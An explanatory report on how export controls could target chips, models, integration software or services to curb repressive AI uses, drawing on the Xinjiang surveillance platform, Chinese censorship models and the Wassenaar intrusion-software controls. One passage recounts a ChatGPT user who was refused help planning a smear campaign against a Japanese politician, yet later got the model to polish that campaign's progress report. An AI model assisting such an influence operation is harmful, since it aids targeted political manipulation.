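# Which layer of the AI stack export controls should target to curb repressive uses

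## What are export controls, and what parts of an AI system can they cover?

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They mostly cover arms and dual-use items, those with both civilian and military or security uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The European Union has its own Dual-Use Regulation. Both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common lists of items to control and apply them through national law.

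The American export control system dates from 1949. According to *Digitizing Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States and its NATO allies wanted to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, and most of the controlled items were physical goods that an inspector could stop at a port. Governments now also want to keep some technology from police and security agencies that would use it for repression, and much of that technology is delivered by download.

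AI makes it harder to decide what to restrict because a working system has several parts from different suppliers. For example, a large city's police force might want live face recognition on 10,000 street cameras and need foreign companies for much of the work. A government that objects could try to withhold the chips, the trained models, the software that connects the parts, or the engineers who keep the system running.

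### How a licence requirement arises

Suppose an American company wants to sell the force a server for matching faces. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists the facts that determine the company's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons programme.

The company starts by classifying the server under the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items, mostly by technical features, and gives each entry a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The company then looks up each reason in the Country Chart, a table with a row for each destination and a column for each reason. An X in the cell means the company needs a licence, unless an exception in the regulations applies. For a few heavily embargoed countries,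 such as Iran and North Korea, separate rules replace the chart.

Many products match no entry on the list. They go into a residual class, EAR99, and the chart does not apply to them. The exporter still has to check a further set of prohibitions that cover everything subject to the EAR, listed or not. These bar dealings with people who have lost their export privileges, dealings with certain end users, exports for certain end uses, and going ahead with a sale knowing that a violation is about to occur. In the official flow chart, reproduced in Howard University's *Export Controls Decision Tree* (2026), an EAR99 item that clears this check can be exported under the designation "No License Required".

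Officials can still approve a sale that requires a licence. BIS has a human rights policy for making that decision, summarised in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). For items listed for "crime control" reasons, it generally considers applications favourably unless there is civil disorder at the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the items to abuse human rights. In October 2020 it extended the policy to items controlled for other reasons. But the policy applies only when another rule requires a licence. If the city police buy an unlisted program and no prohibition applies, BIS does not review the sale.

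### List-based, end-use, end-user and catch-all controls

A list-based control depends on what the item is. The exporter compares the product with a technical description, and the result is the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a secret police force in the same country. Such controls are fairly predictable, as long as the description identifies what the government is worried about.

An end-use control depends on how an item will be used. Under the newest American example, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same chips in the same data centre do not trigger this control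 if the computing power goes to customers from elsewhere.

Regulators have difficulty policing what a buyer uses a product for after delivery. CSIS describes machine tool licences that required the buyer to print a record of what the machine was doing while it ran, for BIS to review. From a log of face searches, BIS could learn which faces the police looked for, but not necessarily why.

End-user controls apply based on who receives an item. The best known is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive US-regulated items without a licence. By July 2024, BIS had added 103 organisations to the list for human rights reasons.

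Catch-all controls are end-use and end-user controls that extend to items not on a control list. Until 2021 the EU had three. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they covered items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, items for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 of the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation added a fourth, for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. EU law defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use item specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems.

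The new control has two triggers, as the law firm Covington explains in *An Overview of the Recast EU Dual Use Regulation* (2021). Either a national authority informs the exporter that the items may serve such a purpose, or the exporter is "aware" of it. The American rules have no close equivalent. The law firm Akin Gump, in its *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, calls this one of the few areas where the EU controls items and activities that the United States does not.

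Catch-all controls can cover new products before regulators add them to a list. But they require exporters to investigate their customers and guess how an official would judge the findings.

### Goods made abroad

American export controls cover many goods that have never been in the United States. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content or meets one of the foreign direct product rules. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, these rules apply when the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, reduces the test to three factors: the finished product, the American inputs used to make it, and the destination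 or buyer.

All three factors matter for AI chips. The advanced computing version of the rule covers chips and computers that match particular entries on the control list, so a foreign factory that makes such a chip with American-derived tools may need permission from BIS to ship it to another foreign country. The November 2026 rule kept this version's worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

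The versions tied to the Entity List drop the limit on the finished product. *Out of Control* gives the example of Seagate, a disk-drive maker that used machines in Singapore to coat disks and sold the finished drives to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company on the Entity List. The drives were EAR99 items, but BIS still brought an enforcement case because the coating machines were the product of controlled US technology. *Out of Control* treats this as overreach and argues that these versions probably breach international law, or soon will.

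Chipmaking depends heavily on American technology. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, put American firms' share of the chipmaking equipment market at 47%. Software can be written with much less American technology. If a foreign company writes a face-matching program without controlled American content or technology, the program falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations, and the company needs no licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to sell it to a city's police.

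### Published information

Technology and software that anyone can obtain are usually exempt. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the US regulation, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. A companion provision exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The Wassenaar lists similarly exempt basic scientific research and information "in the public domain".

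A licence requirement achieves little when buyers can download the software anonymously. Restricting general-purpose AI software would also harm research by cutting American developers off from shared work that the rest of the world would keep using. Flynn, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that companies give this software away deliberately because they gain free improvements and a supply of engineers who already know their tools.

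The exemption for published material doesn't cover some encryption software, or files posted online that are ready to run on a machine that makes gun parts. A government could in principle add an exception for AI, but it would still have to deal with anonymous downloads. For now, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are generally exempt.

American citizens and companies who support a foreign weapons programme may need a licence even if all the software they use is publicly available. In its 2024 proposal, BIS sought to apply the same approach to Americans who support foreign security agencies on its Entity List.

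### Why repression is harder to define than a weapon

Repressive use means state use of technology to commit or support serious human rights violations, such as arbitrary detention or the tracking of dissidents and minorities. Whether a use is repressive depends on who is targeted, what law applies and what happens to that person afterwards, none of which is visible in the product when it is exported.

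Weapons are easier for an exporter to assess than AI. A missile has a range and a payload, and a nerve agent has a chemical formula. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also give licensing officers clear guidance on when to refuse. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI finds nothing comparable for AI, and notes that after years of discussion states have not agreed which military and security uses are dangerous enough to need especially strict controls.

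Police forces everywhere use much the same tools, and some use them lawfully. A system that can find a kidnapped child in a railway station can also find a protest organiser there if an officer loads a different photograph. When BIS asked the public in July 2020 about controls on surveillance technology, exporters and others described airports that use face recognition for safety, investigators who use it under legal safeguards, and carmakers that were developing it for keyless entry. Other commenters described governments that use it to track people's movements and link them to files of fingerprints, iris scans and DNA. In 2024, BIS wrote that there was no longer "any effective difference" between systems that need the subject's cooperation and those that work in secret.

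Half of the 22 comments favoured end-use and end-user controls over lists for this reason. Such controls help, but they still require a definition of the end user. In the same 2024 proposal, BIS defined a "foreign-security end user" as a body with "authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", together with others that perform such functions. Every police force in the world fits that description. BIS therefore proposed to require licences only for state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a US arms embargo or a unilateral US embargo, and to judge each application by its risk to human rights. This is workable but crude, because abusive police forces in other countries would escape the controls, while a metro operator's security staff in an embargoed country might have to wait for a licence.

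European exporters, by contrast, cannot rely on a list of countries, because Article 5 applies whatever the destination. They have to interpret "internal repression" themselves. The Belgian research group GRIP, in *Cybersurveillance and human rights-based catch-all controls* (2022), warns that poorly defined human rights terms could create significant legal uncertainty.

### The four layers

In live face recognition, cameras send video to a model that finds the faces in each frame and turns each face into a list of numbers. A computer compares those numbers with the ones for stored photographs. If two sets are close enough, the software alerts an officer. If the city police check two frames a second from each of their 10,000 cameras, the system has to process 20,000 images every second, day and night.

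Cameras and storage drives are ordinary commercial goods. The argument over AI export controls is about the other inputs, which fall into four layers.

| Layer | What the city police must obtain | How it can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that can handle 20,000 images a second, in servers, in the cameras, or both | Shipment, often inside finished equipment |
| Models | Trained weights for finding and recognising faces | Purchase, free download, or training on the city's own photographs |
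| Integration software | Programs that join the cameras, identity records, watchlists and alerts | Download, or delivery as part of a larger contract |
| Services | Cloud computing or a hosted model, installation, tuning, staff training, updates and repairs | Remote connection or visiting engineers |

The layers sometimes overlap. A "smart" camera may contain both a chip and a model. A force that rents computing power from a cloud company uses chips through the services layer instead of buying them. The November 2026 rule on data centres was meant to block this kind of workaround for Chinese companies.

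Export law also treats the layers differently. Chips are physical goods with measurable performance. A model may count as software or as technology, and Brockmann notes that general software controls apply only to software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, a test that states interpret differently. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet this test. The control list had a separate code for model weights, 4E091, until BIS removed it in November 2026.

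In 2020, Flynn distinguished general-purpose AI software from the narrow tools people build with it. Flynn counted surveillance programs among the narrow tools and thought existing crime-control entries could cover them. The distinction is less clear now because one large model can describe a video, read a number plate and draft the police report. It still applies reasonably well to integration software, which someone has to build around a particular customer's cameras and records.

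Services fit the traditional scheme least well. An engineer who adjusts the system remotely may send no listed item across a border, so the rule has to cover the activity itself.

### Four tests for a control

Whether a layer is a good target depends on four questions.

An export control should define the item it covers clearly enough that exporters can tell from the text of the rule whether a product needs a licence, and that two exporters with the same product reach the same answer. "Chips above a certain processing performance" meets this standard better than "software for oppressive policing".

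An export control meant to keep an item from the city police may also keep it from a hospital, a university or a human rights group. When governments tried to control intrusion software, which gets around a device's protections to extract data or change how the device runs, security researchers feared that the rules would cover their own work.

A buyer can evade an export control through diversion or substitution. Diversion means that a controlled item goes to an unlicensed buyer or use, perhaps through a trading company in a third country. Substitution means that the barred buyer turns to a supplier or product that the control does not cover. Better enforcement can reduce diversion but not substitution, which is legal.

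The effect of an export control depends partly on whether the repression requires the controlled item. If the city police could follow the same people with older chips, a weaker model or officers watching screens, even a perfectly enforced control would change little. However, BIS observed in 2024 that work now done by face recognition used to take thousands of hours by hand and was difficult or impossible at scale, so losing the automated system could spare many people even if the police kept watching a few.

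Most AI export controls now in force were designed for purposes other than curbing repression. Morrison Foerster describes the American controls since October 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, as part of a military and economic contest between the two countries. BIS justified its November 2026 rule by the danger of AI that helps to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. It exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because they do not pose the same threat to national security. A police force matching faces may need far less computing power than a company training a frontier model, so evidence that a chip rule slows the company does not show that it also hinders the police.

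## What have repressive AI systems been built from?

The best-documented repressive system that uses AI is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, have used it since about 2016 to decide whom to investigate and detain. By credible estimates, the authorities there have held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and the Associated Press (AP) later obtained internal emails from a company that sold software for it.

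### How the Xinjiang platform works

For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 took apart a November 2017 version of the app and examined its source code. The researchers had no login, so they could see little of the central system. They filled some of the gaps with procurement notices and interviews with former residents.

The platform collects data from cameras, some of which can recognise faces, and from "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints log ID cards and vehicles, and some also read identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge. Officials on home visits type in details such as a person's height and blood type. The platform also appears to draw on records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and petrol purchases, all linked to the person's national ID number.

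Suppose a man in Xinjiang fills up his brother's car. Equipment at the petrol station reads the number plate, and he has to swipe his ID card. The platform finds that he is not the registered owner and sends an officer an "investigative mission" through the app. The officer questions him, picks an explanation from a menu and records whether the police should look into him further. Officers get similar missions when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, when a phone goes "off-grid" or when someone stays abroad "for too long". On some missions they must also note whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. If a person on a watch list passes through a checkpoint, officers may receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

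*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), AP's main account of its investigation, describes how the data led to detention. Software from the Chinese company Landasoft compiled dossiers on much of the population and tagged people with labels such as "went on pilgrimage". Administrators questioned these people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. A person could lose points for growing a beard or just for being Uyghur. In one week of 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist, was sent to a camp in 2018 after the platform flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan.

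Little of this required advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate", although the central system may have used more complex analysis. The authorities also relied heavily on labour, recruiting nearly 100,000 police officers and sending 200,000 officials on regular home visits.

The system made many mistakes. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the software had classed as high-risk. A former police officer found that cameras often misidentified people, but officers were officially told that "computers cannot lie". Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, told AP that the authorities would rather seize thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. An export control that only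 made such a system less accurate might not have reduced detentions.

It is not entirely clear who built which parts of the platform. Procurement notices name a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, as the platform's supplier, while Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered it. Both companies may have worked on it. Code can also be misleading evidence of a company's involvement. The app contained face recognition code from the Chinese company Face++, but the code did not work and the company said it had no relationship with the platform.

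### What foreign companies supplied

The two main suppliers were Chinese, so AP looked for foreign technology in the products underlying the platform and in the earlier police systems it drew on. Kang's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* describes three years of work on more than 20,000 Landasoft emails, thousands of pages of classified blueprints and ledgers from a Chinese military contractor, and over 4,000 procurement bids. The leaks came through intermediaries who would not give their names. Reporters checked details in the Landasoft material against public records, and three outside experts judged the classified documents authentic.

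The Associated Press (AP) concluded that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Its main findings cover three of the four layers and some ordinary equipment that belongs to none of them. Additional dates and company replies come from AP's *Detailed findings from AP investigation*.

| Layer | Finding | Date | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to camera systems | Until US sanctions | Nvidia says it does not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police; Intel says it follows export controls |
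| Chips | Two Chinese surveillance companies used Nvidia chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by their walk | 2022 | Nvidia says these relationships have ended |
| Integration software | IBM's agents sold i2, a program for police analysts, to Chinese state security and police, including in Xinjiang | 2010s | IBM says it barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet from 2015 and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau |
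| Integration software | IBM, Oracle and Esri sold software for a national police mapping system | 2009 | Esri denies involvement; Oracle did not comment on the record |
| Integration software | HP sold "digital fencing", which alerts police when a listed person leaves an area | 2013 | HP did not respond |
| Services | IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, to design national intelligence and policing systems | 2009 | IBM calls any such dealings "old, stale interactions" |
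| Services | Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure | 2018 | Amazon says the use was brief, very limited and not for the Xinjiang software; Microsoft says any Landasoft data is gone |
| Services | Contractors, often third parties, maintain older IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products for the police | 2025 | Companies that replied say they follow the law |
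| Outside the four layers | Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage and cloud software to police, and to bodies that supply them with data, in Xinjiang and Tibet | As late as 2022 | Dell says it conducts "rigorous due diligence" |

The strongest evidence that American companies "designed" these systems comes from IBM's work with Huadi. The classified blueprints concern the second phase of the Golden Shield, a national programme to digitise the police, and one of them lists "Consolidate Communist Party rule" among its aims. Followers of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, have sued Cisco over its part in the same programme. But the blueprints date from 2009, before face recognition became reliable. They show an American company helping to plan how police would combine and search their records, not how they would use AI.

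The history of i2 shows that such help can outlast the sale. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. In April 2015 Landasoft was showing officials in Xinjiang a similar product of its own, and that autumn it signed contracts with the region's police. In a leaked email, one of Landasoft's project managers acknowledged that the product was based on i2. By then a ban on selling i2 would have come too late to keep the design from Landasoft. A ban before 2011 might have worked, but the officials imposing it would have had to foresee that a reseller would copy the program.

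Trained models barely feature in the findings. IBM and Dell promoted face recognition to Chinese police, and in 2019 Dell advertised a police laptop with "all-race recognition" that it was selling jointly with the Chinese company Yitu. The evidence on cloud computing is also thin. *China's Technogenocide*, a student report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues hosted by the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, cites a later AP investigation which found that Amazon and Microsoft advertise storage for surveillance video to Chinese customers. These advertisements do not prove that either company hosted a system like the Xinjiang platform.

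The companies that replied to AP said they had obeyed the law, and many of the sales probably were legal. The United States banned exports of policing gear to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban does not cover newer technology or general-purpose products that police can also use. Four lawyers told AP that the sales might have violated the spirit of US export law, if not its letter. American sales slowed considerably starting in 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang.

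### Language models in censorship and monitoring

Chinese companies supply most of the newer systems that use language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a commercial market for censorship. Chinese law requires internet companies to police what their users post, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI tools to do this, which they also sell to smaller firms. Baidu's product uses its Ernie models to score text, images, audio and video as users upload them. Depending on the score, the software blocks an item, limits its spread or sends it to a human reviewer, whose decision then helps train the models. Customers can use the product through Baidu's cloud or install it on their own servers.

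The reviewers are still needed because the models do poorly with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party considers sensitive. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen" and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about $420 to $840.

Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, also handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly. Too few people speak these languages to make better models profitable, so the state pays to develop them. A national laboratory founded in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It is doing so partly to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment online and warn officials early.

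Elsewhere, officials are adapting general-purpose models. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. One in Gansu province said its system analyses suspects' movements and vehicles. The prison administration in Fujian said it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports. Ryan and colleagues did not scrutinise these claims in detail, and they warn that agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate. The announcements are therefore better evidence of what officials want than of what the systems can do.

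OpenAI has published evidence from ChatGPT accounts it banned. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a February 2025 case in which a China-linked surveillance operation claimed to monitor social media and supply real-time reports about protests. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user asked for promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people. Neither user had ChatGPT do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body used either tool.

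OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user described 300 operators in one province who ran online campaigns as part of a wider effort to silence critics of the Communist Party. Teams there had reportedly experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and an image recognition model, YOLOv8. OpenAI could not verify this, and it competes with the makers of the Chinese models.

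The same user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found one of the report's hashtags in use online. OpenAI could see the requests and refuse them because it hosts the model. A developer cannot see requests made to an open-weight model that police run on their own computers.

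### Which parts were made for repression?

Most of the chips, servers, databases and cloud services were general-purpose products. A chip that analyses video for the police can do the same for a factory, and a bank might use the same Oracle database as the police. Some sellers did market to the police. In 2022 Seagate advertised hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that help Chinese police "control key persons". The advertisement is good evidence of what Seagate knew about its customers, which would matter under an end-use or end-user control, but it would not help a regulator write a technical description that covers drives used by the police and excludes those used by shopkeepers.

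Most of the models were general-purpose too, with exceptions such as minority-language models developed for monitoring and face recognition that sorts people by ethnicity.

Integration software was the layer most clearly shaped for repression. The Xinjiang platform's rules reflect what the authorities there consider suspicious, including having a relative who recently got a new phone number, and few other customers would want them. But plenty of integration software has mixed uses. Ryan and colleagues found a 2023 tender from a town in Shanghai for a platform, eventually assigned to Baidu, that had to spot illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when crowds gathered.

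Services varied more than any other layer in how much the provider could know about the customer and its purpose. IBM worked with Huadi to design a particular police system with a stated political purpose. Maintaining a police server is ordinary technical work, though the contractor knows who the customer is. A cloud provider may know very little about a customer who opens an account through a self-service website.

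It is much harder to say whether China could have built these systems without the foreign parts. Valentin Weber, who studies Chinese police technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero". Engineers who worked on the Xinjiang systems called foreign software irreplaceable, partly because it performed well and partly because it was compatible with the American products already in place. That compatibility suggests that refusing the first sales would have mattered more than refusing later ones. Chinese companies might still have written a substitute, though, and since 2019 they have replaced some of the American technology.

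The repression in Xinjiang did not depend entirely on computers either. Under Mao, the authorities tied people to their registered place of residence and could detain anyone who left it, and Human Rights Watch compares the controls in Xinjiang to those of that period. New technology let the authorities impose similar controls selectively, while most workers could still travel for their jobs. Without the foreign parts, the campaign might have come later, reached fewer people or relied on cruder methods, but the leaked documents do not show which.

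Nearly all of this evidence comes from China, which has a large surveillance industry. A government without one would have to import much more of the system. It could buy from China, which is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues.

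## What happened when governments controlled intrusion software?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the systems that police and intelligence agencies use to break into phones and computers. The United States took more than eight years to bring its version of the controls into force. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their own work, and American officials went back to the other members to change it. These systems did not depend on AI, but they raise the same drafting problem as integration software. A vendor combines common techniques into a system for a police customer, and the regulator has to describe that system without restricting everyone else who uses the techniques.

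### The sales that led to the controls

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the fallen governments' archives became public and showed that North American and European companies had sold monitoring tools to security agencies in the region, according to *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), the Carnegie Endowment's testimony to the US Helsinki Commission. Press reports from 2011 described a British firm that had offered spyware to Egypt and an Italian firm that was helping Syria build a surveillance system. In France, two human rights groups filed a complaint against the company Amesys over its sales to Libya, and a judicial inquiry followed in 2012.

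The existing control lists did not cover some of these products. Britain and France, which had drawn particular criticism for allowing such exports, proposed two new entries, and the other Wassenaar members accepted them. Several human rights organisations welcomed the decision, partly because Wassenaar had until then dealt with military security.

One of the entries covers "IP network communications surveillance systems", which monitor the internet traffic of large populations to identify people and collect information about them. It caused little trouble because a product falls under the entry only if it performs every function on a list, as BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains, and few ordinary network tools do. The dispute was about the other entry, which covers intrusion software.

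### What the members agreed to control

Under the Wassenaar definition, intrusion software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. One such protection is a sandbox, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the device. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

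The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and the systems, equipment and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. They did not control intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" mostly means technical information, such as instructions or designs.

Suppose the police want to read a journalist's messages. They buy a console from a spyware company and install it on a server. An officer uses the console to build a small program, the intrusion software, for the journalist's model of phone, sends it in a disguised link, and then makes it copy the messages. The export controls apply to the console, not the intrusion software.

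Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains why the malware itself was not controlled, based on talks with officials who had worked on the text. Controlling it would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples. It might also have made a journalist an unlicensed exporter for flying abroad with an infected phone.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software was the weak point. Only a few companies make spyware consoles, but thousands of researchers study how to get past a device's protections, and much of what they write could help someone develop intrusion software.

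### Why researchers thought the entries covered their work

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that not every flaw is exploitable, so the best way to demonstrate a serious one is to write a working exploit. Such an exploit often defeats a protection and makes a program run instructions supplied from outside, in which case it meets the definition of intrusion software. The exploit itself is not a controlled item, but an email explaining how to write it might contain controlled technology.

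Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the definition of intrusion software reached well beyond exploits. Their examples included Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and repair software while it runs, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall. Both change how other programs normally run. The argument relies heavily on that half of the definition, though. A product must also be designed to avoid monitoring or defeat a protection, and it is not obvious that a firewall or a repair tool meets that condition.

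Their point about automation is stronger. Researchers write programs that search for flaws and generate exploits automatically, partly to learn which flaws most urgently need fixing. Such a program is literally software designed to generate intrusion software.

Officials read the entries more narrowly. After its talks, Privacy International believed that neither vulnerability reports nor "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, would need a licence, because being useful to a spyware company did not make an exploit "specially designed" for spyware. However, it also noted that most countries had not defined that term.

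The researchers were right about penetration-testing software. Companies hire testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do, and the testers' programs generate and deliver exploits much as a spyware console does. Explanatory slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement list this software as controlled, alongside malware toolkits for law enforcement. According to the same slides, the controls do not cover malware samples, open-source testing tools or reports to "bug bounty" schemes, which pay people for finding flaws.

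### The American proposal of 2015

The United States normally puts Wassenaar changes into its own rules within about six months. This time BIS took almost a year and a half and then, unusually, published a proposal for comment instead of a final rule.

The rule BIS proposed on 20 May 2015 went further than the text agreed at Wassenaar. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada and removed the usual exemption for mass-market software, which Wassenaar's notes allowed. It would also have controlled "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as technology. Officials would have denied licences by default for any item that contained or supported zero-day exploits, and they could have asked to see an applicant's source code.

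American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A security company might therefore have needed a licence before one of its engineers could discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office.

BIS received almost 300 comments on its proposal. Many said that the entries described the wrong products, that the licensing burden was too heavy, or that the technology control could cripple legitimate research. Google, Cisco and Symantec were among the companies that opposed it. BIS never turned the proposal into a rule.

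On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had asked Wassenaar to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software. That December, the other members did not agree to narrower language. Most had already written the 2013 entries into national law, and the Carnegie Endowment had warned that this would make major revisions difficult. American negotiators tried again in 2017, with technical experts from the security industry in the delegation, and reached a compromise.

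### How the human rights groups wanted to narrow the text

Human rights groups shared many of the researchers' worries, but they wanted BIS to rewrite the rule rather than drop it. The computer scientist Collin Anderson argued for this with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other organisations in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015).

They asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption and issue broad licences for testing tools that went to non-government customers for defensive work. The technology control would apply only when the recipient was a government or the purpose was military or law enforcement. Ordinary researchers would then rarely need a licence, and officials could examine the remaining sales much more strictly.

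This approach depends on telling spyware from a testing tool with similar code. Anderson and the other signatories thought that the way a product was sold and supported would usually reveal which it was. Spyware is expensive, has few customers and needs continued support from the vendor, who advertises it to police forces at specialist trade fairs. The signatories wanted applicants to submit their sales material and disclose whether they sold only to law enforcement, whether they partnered with spyware companies, and which network the customer would install the product on.

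They also objected to lenient treatment for friendly countries. Bahrain, Ethiopia and Morocco all belonged to Country Group B, one of the groups that BIS uses to decide which licence exceptions apply, and all three faced accusations of using commercial spyware against democracy activists. BIS did not draw up these groups with human rights in mind. The signatories wanted a presumption of denial for any customer with a record of abuse, wherever it was.

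Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined, roughly, as software that sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user. This definition identifies something essential, since spyware is useless to the police if it cannot send anything back. But it would apply directly to the program on the victim's phone, which would seem to bring back the difficulty over sharing malware samples. Regulators would also have to decide when an ordinary phone app has properly informed its users.

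### What the 2017 revision fixed

BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes in the December 2017 revision. The members narrowed the references to operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They excluded products that only deliver updates authorised by the system's owner or administrator. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

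Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means giving the people dealing with an attack the information they need. The exemptions settled some, but not all, of the researchers' cases.

| Activity | Why the 2013 entries seemed to cover it | Position after 2017 |
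|---|---|---|
| Reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker | The report may explain how to write an exploit | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| Sending details of an attack to the team repairing the damage | The details may explain how the attacker's software works | Exempt as incident response, if the information is "necessary" |
| Privately discussing an exploit with a researcher who has no part in fixing the flaw | The discussion may contain technology for developing intrusion software | No clear exemption |
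| Publishing an exploit for anyone to download | The exploit may come with instructions for developing others | Exempt, as it already was in 2013, because it is in the public domain |
| Selling commercial penetration-testing software | The program generates and delivers exploits | Still covered |
| Selling a program that installs authorised updates | The program changes how other software runs | Excluded if it does nothing else and does not install intrusion software |

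Testing software remained covered because the exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply only to technology. The change to "command and control" did not help much either, since a testing program also generates and delivers exploits.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, called the progress "substantial and important" in The Hill. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the protection for people who take down networks of hijacked computers. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, was more cautious because the members had not changed the broad definition of intrusion software, which could still include security tools used for neither of the exempt purposes.

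### The rule that the United States adopted

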